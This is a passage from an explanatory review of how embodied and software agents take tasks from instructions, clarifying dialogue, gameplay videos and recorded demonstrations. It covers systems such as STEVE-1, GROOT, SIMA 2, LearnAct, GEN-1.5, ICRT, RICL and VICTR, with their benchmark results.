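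Training on more tasks did not solve the problem. OpenVLA-OFT, one of Kim and colleagues' models, lost 33.2 points when instructions were paraphrased after fine-tuning on the Goal tasks alone, and 32.4 after fine-tuning on four times as many tasks. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) later compared models on the same paraphrases, and the best reached 82.2%. Robustness to paraphrases also differs from robustness to visual changes. The model that performed best in that comparison when scenes changed came only fourth on paraphrases.

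Robots get little practice with varied language from their training data. In *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026) counted the instructions in five widely used collections and compared them with ALFRED, a household-task dataset designed around language.

| Dataset | Sentences | Different sentences | Different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 3.7 million | 577 | 49 |
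| BRIDGE | 864,000 | 11,693 | 1,189 |
| TacoPlay | 214,000 | 403 | 74 |
| Language Table | 7.0 million | 127,370 | 928 |
| LIBERO | 6,500 | 112 | 79 |
| ALFRED | 162,000 | 126,005 | 2,627 |

RT-1's 49-word vocabulary does not include "all", "not" or "if", so a policy trained only on those instructions would never have seen a collective description like "all the blocks". Across the datasets, fewer than 2% of instructions contain a negation or a condition. Wanna and colleagues examined only the text and did not train policies on more varied language, so narrow data is a plausible but unproven cause of the failures.

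### Letting a language model expand the request

One response is to put a language model between the user and the policy as a planner. Given the scene and the request "put all the blocks in the tray", the planner produces three explicit commands and sends them to the policy one at a time. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot with such a planner. Rewordings of the request never reach the policy, which moves the arm, but the planner still has to interpret them correctly.

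Xu and Wu's results indicate that a perfect planner, by turning every collective description into an explicit command, would raise π0.5's success rate on tasks with several events from about 13% to about 23.5%. Sending the commands separately would raise it further. The policy would then cause most of the remaining failures.

*Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (2026) presents a system that finds relevant objects, such as cups or drinks, when someone says "I'm thirsty". Its plans were right more than 80% of the time, but a planner can only guess at a preference that neither the words nor the scene reveals, such as whether the person wants water or juice.

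### Asking the user

A robot can ask for that missing information. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built such a robot in *Ask-to-Clarify*. Its vision-language model, which has 2 billion weights, reads the request and looks at the scene. If the request is ambiguous, the model asks a question and keeps the arm still until it has worked out what the user wants. It then writes a precise instruction for a second network that controls the arm. If the requested object is missing, the model refuses the request.

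The vision-language model learned from 1,150 synthetic dialogues, and its weights were then frozen while a second network learned from 410 demonstrations. Training even part of the vision-language model on robot movements made it lose the ability to ask questions, and the robot failed every task.

Lin and colleagues tested the system on a real arm with 11 tasks and 20 attempts at each. In one task, the user wanted a particular fruit out of an apple, a peach and an orange, but said "put the fruit on the plate". A policy that chose among the three at random and then succeeded 79% of the time would put the right fruit on the plate in about 26% of attempts.

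| System | Request it received | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ask-to-Clarify | Ambiguous, with questions allowed | 82.7% |
| Large language model that asks questions and instructs π0 | Ambiguous, with questions allowed | 78.2% |
| π0 | Clear | 79.1% |
| Large language model that asks questions and runs fixed movement routines | Ambiguous, with questions allowed | 8.6% |

When Lin and colleagues' system could ask questions, it succeeded about as often with ambiguous requests as with clear ones, so few failures came from the dialogue. Its lead over the larger language model paired with π0 was about 10 attempts in 220, which could be chance. The last row shows that questions help little when the robot lacks the skill to carry out the answer.

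The test favoured the system because its training dialogues were based on images from the same 11 tasks, so it had practised asking about these kinds of objects and colours. The results don't show whether it would ask useful questions about an unfamiliar job. They also don't measure the time users spend answering, and being asked which blocks belong in "all the blocks" would be a nuisance when the camera image already shows which ones are meant.

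A robot also has to recognise when it lacks enough information. *CLARA* (2026) reports that vision-language models interpreting vague commands on their own tend to overestimate how well they understand them. Its clarifying questions made results more consistent and closer to what users intended, but the researchers have yet to extend the method to robots in real environments.

### Collecting more varied instructions

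Researchers could also train policies on language closer to what people use. Wanna and colleagues suggest having language models paraphrase existing labels, and asking annotators to use new words or constructions that the data lacks, such as negation. Paraphrases need no new recordings because the movement stays the same. Labels for different tasks in the same scene do need new recordings, and Hou and Zhao had limited success when they fine-tuned π0.5 on several such tasks at once.

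Neither Wanna and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues measured how much paraphrased training data would help. Kim and colleagues did not test this because sentences generated for training might overlap with those in their test. Another option is a pretrained sentence encoder, which helped Lynch and Sermanet's policy handle unfamiliar synonyms without extra robot labels.

Paraphrases of single-step commands would still leave out the requests that lowered π0.5's performance the most. To learn what "clear the table" means, a policy needs recordings of whole jobs labelled with their purpose, but most of DROID's commands describe one short step.

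## Game and phone agents: text, gameplay video and recorded steps

Agents that play video games or operate apps can receive tasks through the same kinds of signal as robots, but they act through key presses, mouse movements and taps. In 2023, researchers used the game Minecraft to compare written instructions with short clips and longer gameplay videos. Phone and computer agents built on language models already handle language well, so they are a good test of what a demonstration adds to an instruction.

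### STEVE-1: turning a sentence into a visual goal

In Minecraft, players gather materials, craft tools and build things in a world of blocks. OpenAI's VPT learned to play it from 70,000 hours of web videos, labeled with key presses and mouse movements that another model had estimated. But VPT had no reliable way to receive a task. *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) added one for about $60 of computing.

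The agent combines two models. The first is a policy, fine-tuned from VPT to reach visual goals. Each goal is a clip of 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds, compressed into a vector by MineCLIP, a model that gives similar vectors to Minecraft clips and to sentences that describe them. The goals come from hindsight relabelling, which picks a moment 15 to 200 timesteps ahead in a recording, uses the clip from that moment as the goal for every step up to it, and then picks the next moment. The policy therefore also learns to switch goals in the middle of a game. Its training data was 54 million frames, about a month of play, with no text.

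The second model is a small network that translates the vector for a sentence into the vector for a clip of the result. If y is the sentence, z the goal vector and τ the agent's behaviour, then

p(τ, z | y) = p(z | y) × p(τ | z)

Only the first factor needs written labels. People described 2,000 clips, which add up to 27 minutes of play and took a few hours to label. A language model wrote another 8,000 instructions, and MineCLIP found the five closest clips for each of the 10,000 texts. Most of the agent's understanding of language comes from MineCLIP. The researchers removed every instruction containing "dirt" or "dig" from the translation network's training data, and the agent still dug holes when asked.

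Even with a goal, the policy often fell back on VPT's usual behaviour. To correct this, Lifshitz and colleagues borrowed a method from image generators called classifier-free guidance. It computes a score for each action with and without the goal, and exaggerates the difference:

guided score = (1 + λ) × score with goal − λ × score without goal

For example, an agent might score walking at 3 and digging at 0 without a goal, and at 2 and 1 with the goal "get dirt". Using the scores with the goal, it would dig only 27% of the time. Guidance with λ at 1 doubles each of these scores and subtracts the score without the goal. Walking then scores 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 and digging scores 2 × 1 − 0 = 2, so the agent digs 73% of the time. The best values of λ in the experiments were between 5 and 7. Guidance increased the wood that the agent collected 15-fold and the dirt 7.5-fold.

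With text instructions, STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt and 4.9 times as much wood as VPT did without instructions. Rewording the instruction nearly tripled the average amount of dirt collected, from 9.2 blocks with "get dirt" to 26.7 with "get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt, gather a ton of dirt, collect dirt". The longer wording adds no information for a human reader, but it presumably gave the translation network a clearer indication of which clips to aim for.

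A user can also skip the translation network and supply a clip directly, which often worked better than text. The policy is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the goal vector. Lifshitz and colleagues suggest that the translation loses some meaning and that sentences are more ambiguous than clips.

Clips can be ambiguous too. Given a clip of a player punching a cow, the agent sometimes ran to the nearest animal of any kind and punched that. If the clip showed a player hitting a block without breaking it, the agent avoided breaking blocks, although the player was probably about to break the block.

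STEVE-1 also needed longer jobs split into steps. It almost never built a tower when given only that goal, but it succeeded half the time when given a clip of collecting dirt and then a clip of building a tower.

### GROOT: a gameplay video as the instruction

Like a goal image, a clip of an outcome doesn't show how the player got there. In *GROOT*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead gave their agent a 6.4-second video (128 frames) of the activity.

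GROOT learns to follow videos by imitating them. An encoder compresses a segment of recorded play into a vector g, and the policy has to reproduce the player's actions in that same segment, given g and the frames so far. The loss is

L = Σ_t [ −log π(a_t | s_1, …, s_t, g) + 0.01 × D_KL( q(g | s_0, …, s_T) ‖ p(g | s_0, …, s_t) ) ]

The first term is behaviour cloning. On its own, it would let the encoder fill g with details of that particular recording, such as where each tree stood. The second term discourages this using D_KL, which measures how far the encoder's probability distribution for g after the whole segment is from a prediction of it based on the earlier frames alone. Information that the earlier frames don't reveal therefore adds to the loss, so g should contain it only if it helps to predict the actions.

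A player with an axe in front of a tree may chop it down or walk past. The earlier frames show the tree and the axe but not the choice, so g most needs to contain the choice. In tests, the second term about doubled the amount of seagrass GROOT collected and increased the amount of wood by half, but it made no significant difference to shooting a bow, which depends less on the surroundings.

GROOT was trained on about 2,000 hours of gameplay without written labels. Instead, the user has to provide a video for each new task. Cai and colleagues had players record six videos per task and chose the most suitable one. They found that GROOT was quite sensitive to which video they chose.

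They compared agents on 30 tasks by showing people pairs of gameplay videos and asking which agent had done the task better. These are the ratings after 1,500 comparisons, each with an uncertainty of 0.8 or 0.9:

| Agent | Task signal | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| GROOT | Video of the activity | 29.1 |
| STEVE-1 | Clip of the outcome | 25.8 |
| STEVE-1 | Sentence | 24.6 |
| VPT, fine-tuned on the early game | None | 22.2 |

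Experienced human players scored 34.2. The gap between STEVE-1's two signals is small enough to be due to chance. GROOT's lead is larger, but GROOT is also a different model, trained differently, so the signal may not explain all of the lead. The results by task type fit the explanation better. GROOT's lead was especially large in building and tool use, where the method matters. STEVE-1 with clips did better at crafting, where the training data contains many examples of the outcome.

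Mining for diamonds is a clearer case. Diamonds lie deep underground, so the agent had to dig down to level 12 and then tunnel sideways without changing depth. GROOT received one video of each activity and found diamonds in 4 of 25 attempts, while STEVE-1 found none in 25. The difference could be chance, but STEVE-1 also soon sank to the unbreakable rock at the bottom and got stuck, whichever clip the researchers tried.

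GROOT is weak at following text instructions. Cai and colleagues trained its encoder from scratch, partly because MineCLIP can handle only 16 frames, but this meant losing MineCLIP's link between video clips and sentences. They later replaced the video encoder with a text encoder, trained on labels from the game's event log, and kept the policy frozen. In 30 seconds of play, the wood collected rose from 0.4 to 3.7 pieces, but the seagrass collected stayed at about 1.2. Cai and colleagues say that text control is still weak.

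### SIMA 2: text, sketches and images in unfamiliar games

In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) fine-tuned one of the company's Gemini models to play games, instead of connecting separate encoders to a policy. Gemini already accepts text and images. SIMA 2 writes its actions as text in a fixed format, which software converts into key presses and mouse movements.

Most of its training data consists of recordings of people playing games. In some, the players described their own actions afterwards, much like the annotators of robot play data. In others, one person followed another's live instructions. The team points out that a description written afterwards may not match what the player intended, whereas a live instruction causes the actions that follow. Gemini added reasoning and dialogue to a smaller set of recordings, and the researchers then trained the agent further with rewards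 on tasks that software could check.

Without gameplay training, Gemini models rarely succeeded at tasks in SIMA 2's training games, despite their command of language. The small model that SIMA 2 is based on succeeded in 3.2% of tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1, an earlier agent that had learned language only from annotated gameplay, and came close to the success rate of experienced human players.

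SIMA 2 accepts indirect instructions, such as a request to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato". It follows instructions in French, German and Chinese, although its gameplay data was only in English, and it took an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji as a request to chop down a tree. A user can also draw on the game screen to mark a place or a path, or supply a sketch of an object to find. The team gives examples of these inputs but no success rates, so it's unclear how reliably the agent follows them.

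The researchers tested SIMA 2 with text instructions in two games that were not in the gameplay data, Minecraft and ASKA, a survival game about Vikings. Its success rate was more than 10 percentage points above SIMA 1's in both. In Minecraft, it completed tasks of 26 of the 50 types, while SIMA 1 completed tasks of only two. The tasks are also hard for people who have never played these games, who succeeded on their first attempts in about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks.

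Minecraft was only partly new to SIMA 2, because Gemini was trained on web data and the web has a lot of material about the game. ASKA, released in June 2024, is a better test of SIMA 2 on an unfamiliar game.

In a third game, *The Gunk*, a person guided SIMA 2 through the first 15 to 20 minutes with written instructions. At one point the person told it to clear away slime, which required a suction tool unlike anything in its training. SIMA 2 worked out from the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen that it should hold down the mouse button.

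In the game ASKA, SIMA 2 had trouble with the crafting menu, which differs from the menus in its training games. The researchers had Gemini propose tasks and score the agent's attempts, then trained the agent on the results, without recording demonstrations of the menu. SIMA 2 passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of ASKA tasks at first, and all of them after several rounds of training. Gemini's scores served as both the training signal and the test, which could inflate the improvement. But the agent trained on tasks that Gemini proposed also got much further when a person directed it through the game, and built a shelter within an hour.

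The SIMA Team lists short memory among the agent's limits, since the agent can use only a small context window if it is to react quickly. A long gameplay video would therefore probably be an awkward way to tell it what to do, for much the same reason that demonstrations were awkward for Gato.

### LearnAct: a phone agent with and without recorded steps

A phone app usually waits for the next tap, so a phone agent has time to process a longer prompt. In *LearnAct*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took advantage of this to test what recorded steps add to a written instruction.

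Their system prepares a demonstration in three stages:

1. A vision-language model looks at the screen before and after each recorded action and describes the action in words. A tap at certain coordinates becomes "On Search Page, click the search box, to enter keywords". The model also notes information that later steps will need, such as a price.
2. When the user gives a new instruction, the system finds the recorded tasks with the most similar instructions.
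3. The agent receives the new instruction, the current screenshot, its own earlier actions and the recorded steps as text, and chooses one action.

The final prompt leaves out the demonstration's screenshots. A 14-step task takes up only 14 short lines, so the whole demonstration fits, which usually wasn't possible with Gato.

The main test has 251 tasks in nine apps. For each task, the demonstrations show other tasks in the same app. The score is the share of steps in which the agent chose the same action as the person who recorded the task. A tap counts as correct if its distance from the person's tap is no more than 14% of the screen's width.

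| Model | No demonstration | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.3% | 51.7% | 55.6% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71.8% | 77.3% | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 77.5% | 82.8% | 81.9% | 82.1% |

All three models are old by 2026 standards, so the differences within each row matter more than the scores. The first demonstration helped far more than the second or third. UI-TARS, which its developers had already trained to operate screens, did best with one demonstration. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL and UI-TARS on 2,001 training tasks before testing them with demonstrations. They don't make clear whether they fine-tuned the versions tested without demonstrations in the same way, so some of the gain for these two models may come from fine-tuning.

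A second test measured whether the agent could finish 101 tasks on a live Android system. With one demonstration, success rose from 9.9% to 21.1% for Qwen2-VL and from 18.1% to 32.8% for UI-TARS. That put the 7-billion-weight UI-TARS close to the much larger GPT-4o, which scored 34.5% with a text description of the screen's contents but no demonstration. UI-TARS still failed about two thirds of the tasks, even though the demonstrations showed how to do the same 101 tasks, with possible differences in details such as a date or a title.

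The researchers left Gemini out of the live test because it had completed few tasks in early trials. It got 51.7% of individual steps right. If each step were an independent chance, it would get all 14 steps of a typical task right about once in 10,000 attempts. The odds are better in real tasks because an agent can take a different route or correct a mistake.

### What the recorded steps supplied

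Liu and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, and the results suggest that much of Gemini's 32-point gain had little to do with the particular task. This makes the gain weaker evidence that demonstrations convey something instructions lack.

| What Gemini received with the instruction | Correct steps |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.3% |
| A similar task, without descriptions of the actions | 40.6% |
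| A randomly chosen task, with descriptions | 41.6% |
| A similar task, with descriptions | 51.7% |

A randomly chosen demonstration provided about 22 of the 32 points. Such a demonstration would rarely show how to do the requested task, but it would show what a correct answer looks like, including how to write the coordinates of a tap. Gemini seems to have needed that, because without a demonstration it chose the right kind of action, such as a tap or a swipe, in about two thirds of steps but got the whole action right, including where to tap or what to type, in only about 15% to 22%. The other 10 points came from choosing a demonstration of a similar task, and they are a better estimate of what Gemini learned about the task.

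UI-TARS already knew how to operate a screen, so its results are more informative about the apps. One demonstration raised its accuracy from 66.0% to 84.0% in a to-do app and from 68.1% to 79.9% in Gmail. Accuracy barely changed in Yelp and fell from 92.6% to 89.3% in the messaging app Signal. The demonstration helped most in apps where the model had been doing poorly. The gain also depended on how closely the recording resembled the new task. It was 6.6 points when both the screens and the actions were very similar, and 2.8 points when neither was.

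One of the live tasks was to delete a calendar event, and the instruction gave the app, date, time and title. This specifies the result, but not which screen lists the event or where the delete button is. A recording shows both. It also shows the title of the event that the person deleted, which the agent must not copy if the new request is for a different event. The agent can avoid this by taking the goal from the new instruction and the steps from the recording. DeL-TaCo combined its two signals for a similar reason.

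Liu and colleagues also hope demonstrations will teach an agent a user's own way of doing things, such as how someone likes to set up their smart home or how a company has arranged its software. Their tests don't measure this. An agent does score higher in the main test for matching a person's choices, but an equally good route would count as a mistake, and the demonstrations don't come from one user with consistent habits. Testing for preferences would require tasks that two users do differently, with the same instruction and a recording from each.

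### Following a recording and writing it down

Recordings of computer work can be long, and the agent has to keep track of its place in them. *UI-Mate* (2026) divides a demonstration into subtasks. At each step, the agent receives every subtask's goal, marked as completed, current or upcoming, but the detailed actions for only the current one. This keeps the prompt short while still including the overall plan. The demonstration can show the same task or a closely related one, and it is optional, so the agent also has to work from the instruction alone.

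*Work2Skill* (2026) replaces the recording with written guidance. The researchers collected 350 demonstrations of people working on computers. An AI agent studies the recorded evidence, then writes and revises a reusable description of the procedure, called a skill. Another agent follows the skill without access to the recording. The method had the highest success rates of those compared on two sets of computer tasks, one of them a subset of the widely used OSWorld-Verified benchmark. This held for each of the four models tested as the second agent.

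A written skill is a long instruction that someone conveyed by doing the job instead of describing it. Any model that reads text can use it, whereas GROOT's video vectors are useful only to the policy that trained with them. A person can also read the skill and correct it. But the agent that follows it doesn't have the recording, so it misses any detail the writer left out, such as a user's habit of saving a copy first.

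## GEN-1.5 and retrieved demonstrations: new tasks from recorded examples

Software can turn a recorded tap into a sentence such as "click the search box" with very little loss, but the movement that opens a stiff zip is much harder to put into words. Several robot models of 2026 therefore take the recording itself, including camera images and actions, into their context window. Gato's designers wanted to do this in 2022, but only about a third of a second of a robot demonstration fitted in its context window.

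### GEN-1.5: one demonstration in a 30-second window

In August 2026, Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* introduced a robot model that can attempt a task after a single example. GEN-1.5 takes in video, language and the robot's sensor readings, and outputs movements at 100 steps a second. The user inserts a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds into the model's 30-second context window, and the robot's latest observations fill the rest.

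A person can record the demonstration with a pair of handheld grippers, or the user can reuse a recording of the robot's own work. Both kinds of recording contain observations and actions. The model has to infer the goal and reach it from a different starting position, with no change to its weights.

Generalist AI tested the model on ten short tasks, such as opening jars, working zips and taking money out of a wallet. With one demonstration as the prompt, the model succeeded 59% of the time on average. The company also fine-tuned it for ten gradient steps (updates of the weights) on five minutes of recordings per task, or about 50 demonstrations. This was 25 to 100 times as much recorded demonstration as the prompt contained, and success rose to 83%. In some cases, prompting did better than fine-tuning for one to five steps on the same recordings.

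Ten training steps changed the model's weights by less than 0.15%. The company concludes that such brief training slightly rearranges knowledge the model already has. It compares both methods to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows".

### Chained prompts and simulated prompts

A user can put two demonstrations in the window to have the robot do one task after the other. In the company's example, one recording shows someone unzipping a pencil pouch and another, made separately, shows someone taking money out. GEN-1.5 did both in order, and in between it repositioned its hands and changed its grip, which neither recording showed. Two 12-second demonstrations would leave only six seconds of the 30-second window for the robot's own observations, and three would not fit.

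The demonstration can also come from a simulator, where a script or a trained program can produce it without a physical robot. GEN-1.5's pretraining included no simulated data, yet the real robot could follow simulated demonstrations with objects of different sizes in new positions. In some cases, it could also reproduce a task that a person did with bare hands in front of its cameras. The company shows examples of both but gives no success rates.

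### Why it might work, and what the figures leave out

Generalist AI did not train GEN-1.5 to use demonstrations. During pretraining, which had run for more than eight months, the model learned to predict actions from continuous recordings of activity in homes, warehouses and factories. Using a demonstration as a prompt makes the model's input jump suddenly from one time and place to another, which never happened in the pretraining data.

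The company offers two hypotheses. The first is that physical activity has the same patterns that research on language models has linked to in-context learning: something that has just appeared is likely to appear again soon (the data is "bursty"), and a few items are very common while many are rare. The second is that manual work is repetitive. Someone packing boxes makes much the same movements for each box, so a model can predict the next few seconds better by continuing the pattern from the last cycle. A prompt would then work like a previous cycle. The company has tested neither hypothesis. One way to check the second would be to train a smaller model on data without the repetitive stretches.

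All the figures are the developer's own. The post omits results for individual tasks and the number of attempts. The two averages have standard deviations of 10 and 9 points, but the post doesn't specify what varied.

A more serious omission is the success rate without a prompt. A model with this much pretraining might try to open a closed jar even if nobody prompted it. In a live recording, an operator prompts the robot to unzip the pouch and then to take out the money. But the pouch was presumably closed for the first task and open for the second, so the robot could have inferred each task from the scene. A better test would be to give the model two different demonstrations in the same scene.

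It is also unclear how new the ten tasks were. The company did not deliberately add them to the pretraining data, but it chose them without regard to what the data contained. In *Introducing S1*, a post from the same month, competitor Skild AI objects that such work mostly covers tasks that are short or already present in pretraining.

### ICRT and RICL: training a policy to use its prompt

Other researchers train the policy to use demonstrations. *In-Context Imitation Learning via Next-Token Prediction* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early example, ICRT. It compresses the robot's observations at each timestep into one token and the action into another. Its window of 512 timesteps, about 34 seconds, can therefore hold up to five demonstrations. Each training sequence joins several recordings of the same task. One or more recordings at the start serve as the prompt, and the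 loss covers only the actions after the prompt.

When the loss also counted the actions in the prompt, success on unseen tasks fell from 79.2% to 22.5%. At the start of a prompt, only the scene indicates the task, so the model has to guess. Fu and colleagues suspect that training on these guesses taught it to ignore the prompt later as well.

The tests were 60 attempts on a real arm, using familiar movements and sometimes unfamiliar objects. A similar policy given a goal image succeeded 20.0% of the time. It did especially badly at poking an object, succeeding 6.7% of the time compared with ICRT's 93.3%, because the scene often looks much the same before and after a poke.

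As with written instructions, the training scenes have to allow several tasks, or the policy can ignore the prompt. ICRT never succeeded when trained only on about 2,000 recordings from DROID, where many scenes allow only one task. It reached a 73.3% success rate with only 1,098 new recordings, made in scenes that each allowed more than two tasks. This comparison overstates the effect of the scenes, because the new recordings also came from the robot used in the tests.

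In *RICL*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2025) adapted their earlier game-playing agent, REGENT, to robots. They started from π0-FAST-DROID, a VLA that could not learn from demonstrations in its context, and trained it further on 400 demonstrations of 20 simple tasks. For a new task, the user supplies 10 to 20 demonstrations. As in REGENT, the software keeps retrieving the recorded moments most similar to the current one, and the closer the nearest match, the more weight its action gets. RICL retrieves four at a time and compares only camera images.

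The researchers tested RICL on eight tasks with unfamiliar objects or movements, such as dragging a squeegee, with 20 demonstrations and ten attempts per task. The original VLA succeeded in 2 of 80 attempts (2.5%) and RICL in 25 (31.25%). With only five demonstrations of one task, RICL began to behave like the original model and in one attempt moved an apple instead of the plate underneath it. It also struggled with movements very different from those in its training, such as a tennis forehand.

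### Copying the recorded actions

A demonstration shows a complete solution to a slightly different problem. If the block was 10 centimetres further left in the recording than it is now, repeating the recorded movement puts the gripper in the wrong place. But in training, the recorded actions are often close to the correct ones, so a policy can lower its loss by copying them and relying less on the camera images.

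*ICI-VLA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried to prevent this in a model that writes its actions as numbers in ordinary text. Such a model produces one number at a time and can simply continue the sequence it has already written. During training, the researchers masked some of those earlier numbers to encourage the model to rely more on the current images when predicting the next one.

They also changed what the model retrieves. A vision-language model cut about 11,200 recordings into some 140,000 short examples, each covering part of a subtask such as closing a drawer. To train the search, the researchers first kept the 64 examples closest in meaning and then compared their movements by dynamic time warping. This method finds the alignment W of two paths that makes the total distance between matched points smallest:

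DTW = min_W Σ₍ᵤ,ᵥ₎∈W δ(pᵤ, qᵥ)

Here pᵤ and qᵥ are gripper positions on the two paths and δ is the distance between them. Suppose one gripper rises through heights of 0, 1, 2 and 3 centimetres, and another waits a moment before rising, so its heights are 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Comparing the first four moments in order gives a total difference of 3. Dynamic time warping matches both of the second gripper's zeros to the first gripper's zero, which gives a difference of 0. The robot's future path is unknown when it acts, so the search network learns to find the example with the best-matching movement using only the images, instructions and robot state.

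The table shows average success on two sets of simulated tasks. RoboTwin 2.0, the harder set, consists of tasks for two-armed robots.

| Version | LIBERO | RoboTwin 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-0, a similar model without demonstrations | 94.5% | 34.6% |
| Demonstrations, without masking | 71.5% | 10.7% |
| Masking, without matching by movement | 92.5% | 31.4% |
| Masking, without filtering by meaning | 88.4% | 38.1% |
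| Full ICI-VLA | 97.7% | 60.4% |

Using demonstrations without masking appears to have been worse than using none, even though the search returned the same examples as in the full version. The comparison with VLA-0 is only approximate because its scores come from a different training and testing procedure. The other four rows can be compared fairly and show that masking helps, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't prove copying caused the failures.

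ICI-VLA's simulation results are also weak evidence of how well it handles new tasks, because the test recordings were new but the same tasks could appear in the training data and the library of examples. In tests on a real two-armed robot, with new objects, layouts and instructions, ICI-VLA succeeded in 83.2% of 1,000 attempts, compared with 66.4% for π0 and 63.0% for VLA-0.

### VICTR: finding the right stage of the task

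An example can come from the right task but the wrong moment. The camera images just before and just after a robot lets go of a block are almost identical, but the next action is to open the gripper in the first case and to move the arm away in the second. A search by visual similarity can easily confuse the two.

In November 2026, Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICTR*, replaced visual similarity with an estimate of how far the task has progressed. The user provides ten demonstrations of each new task. The software cuts them into chunks of one second, or 30 actions, and estimates the progress at the start of each chunk. While the robot works, it repeats three steps:

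1. Estimate the robot's progress. A network receives the current images, the instruction and the shortest of the ten demonstrations, which probably has the fewest mistakes and retries. It assigns a probability p_b to each of 201 levels, from 0 at the start of the task to 1 at success. The estimate is their average, v̂ = Σ_b (b/200) p_b, with b running from 0 to 200.
2. Choose the matching part of the demonstrations. If v̂ᵢ is the progress at the start of chunk i, the software picks the chunk with the smallest difference |v̂ − v̂ᵢ|.
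3. Predict the actions. A version of π0.5, trained to use such examples, receives the chunk's images, robot state and actions, followed by the current observation and the instruction. It outputs the next second of movement.

If the robot's estimated progress is 0.50, for example, the system chooses a chunk at 0.49 over one at 0.70, even if the second looks more like the current scene. Because the estimate is an average, it can point to the wrong stage when two stages are likely. If the network assigns half its probability to 0.2 and half to 0.8, the estimate is also 0.5, and the system chooses a chunk from a stage to which the network assigned no probability.

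The researchers trained the estimator on progress labels from Robo-Dopamine, an existing model that compares each frame with the last frame of the episode. Robo-Dopamine can't guide a robot directly, because the last frame doesn't exist until the task is over.

Macesanu and colleagues tested four methods on eight tasks that were not in the training data, such as uncapping a black marker, stacking three cubes and hitting an aubergine with a mallet. Each method had ten attempts per task. They measured progress as the share of a task's milestones that the robot reached.

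| How the policy gets its example | Success | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| No example (fine-tuned π0.5) | 6.2% | 28.9% |
| Visual similarity | 15.0% | 42.1% |
| Estimated progress (VICTR) | 23.8% | 55.5% |
| Both combined | 21.2% | 47.8% |

These success rates correspond to 5, 12, 19 and 17 successes in 80 attempts. The improvement over π0.5 is too large to attribute to chance, and all four methods had the same amount of training. VICTR's lead of seven successes over visual similarity could be chance, although VICTR also leads on progress, by a wider margin. The paper's list of contributions gives slightly different success rates, 2.7% for π0.5 and 25.0% for VICTR.

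The method depends on a good estimator. On four of the unseen tasks, VICTR reached 62.7% progress with its own estimator and at most 29.2% with the alternative estimators. The estimator also relies on the reference demonstration. On unseen tasks, its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with human judgements when it had the demonstration and 0.49 when it didn't.

Copying also appeared to hurt performance when the researchers added RICL's copying formula to π0.5. Success fell to 0.5%, which they attribute to objects being in different places than in the demonstrations. They removed the formula from the version in the table.

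In a small pilot study, GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot with and without the ten demonstrations. It had five attempts at each of two tasks. It put a square on a peg once with the demonstrations and once without them, and never managed to sort the items. The researchers suggest that the model could already plan the tasks and that precise movement was harder. If so, demonstrations that could only teach it the plan would add little.

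### Demonstrations from the wrong task or a different layout

A policy that relies on demonstrations can follow the wrong one. In *StellaVLA*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the same trained model the right demonstration, no demonstration, or one from another task, always with the correct written instruction. The demonstration included key images and a written account of each subgoal and movement.

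| Demonstration | All LIBERO tasks | Goal suite |
|---|---|---|
| Right task | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| None | 62.4% | 24.8% |
| Wrong task | 44.9% | 0.0% |

In the Goal suite, where all the tasks share a scene, StellaVLA never succeeded when given a wrong demonstration, even though the instruction was correct. Training had always supplied a demonstration of the right task, so it did little to make the model rely on the instruction. The failures show that the model used the demonstration, but not that demonstrations were needed to do well on these tasks, since a similar model trained without them averaged 96.6%.

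Demonstrations also helped StellaVLA very little when the layout of the objects changed. It scored only 0.1 points higher than the model trained without demonstrations, compared with 23.5 points higher when the camera moved and 19.7 points higher when the images were noisy. The demonstration still described the right steps, but its recorded movements led to the objects' old positions.

A model can avoid this problem. Skild AI's S1, whose prompt is a human video without robot actions, performed well when objects were up to 30 centimetres from their places in the video. Skild AI reports a large drop in performance only when the new layout required a different plan, with half the actions switched to the other arm. S1's training demonstrations could come from a different scene, viewpoint or body than the robot's own, so copying positions would not have worked. StellaVLA was trained on LIBERO,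 where layouts hardly vary, so its training did little to discourage copying.

RICL has a similar limit. It worked despite small changes in camera position and background, but Sridhar and colleagues report that it can't yet handle larger differences between the demonstrations and the test.

### When retrieved examples help

*When Does Retrieval Help?* (Liu, Köster and colleagues, October 2026) compared four ways of choosing RICL's examples. The researchers trained the policy on 20 simulated LIBERO tasks and tested it on 25 others, with ten attempts at each. The library held 20 demonstrations of every test task, and the software could retrieve moments from any of them. They left out RICL's copying formula.

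The table also shows how many of the retrieved examples came from the task the robot was doing. The researchers measured this separately for situations from an expert's recording and situations the robot got into by itself.

| Examples chosen by | Success | Same task, expert's situations | Same task, robot's situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image | 40.0% | 87.2% | 51.8% |
| Image and robot state | 36.8% | 87.9% | 48.9% |
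| The VLA's internal features | 40.4% | 83.1% | 38.7% |
| Chance | 26.0% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

The three deliberate methods did about equally well, and the differences between them could be chance. All of them found the right task far less often when the robot was acting than on expert recordings. This is covariate shift again, and it means the robot gets worse guidance when it needs help. Testing a retrieval method only on expert recordings therefore makes it look more reliable than it is.

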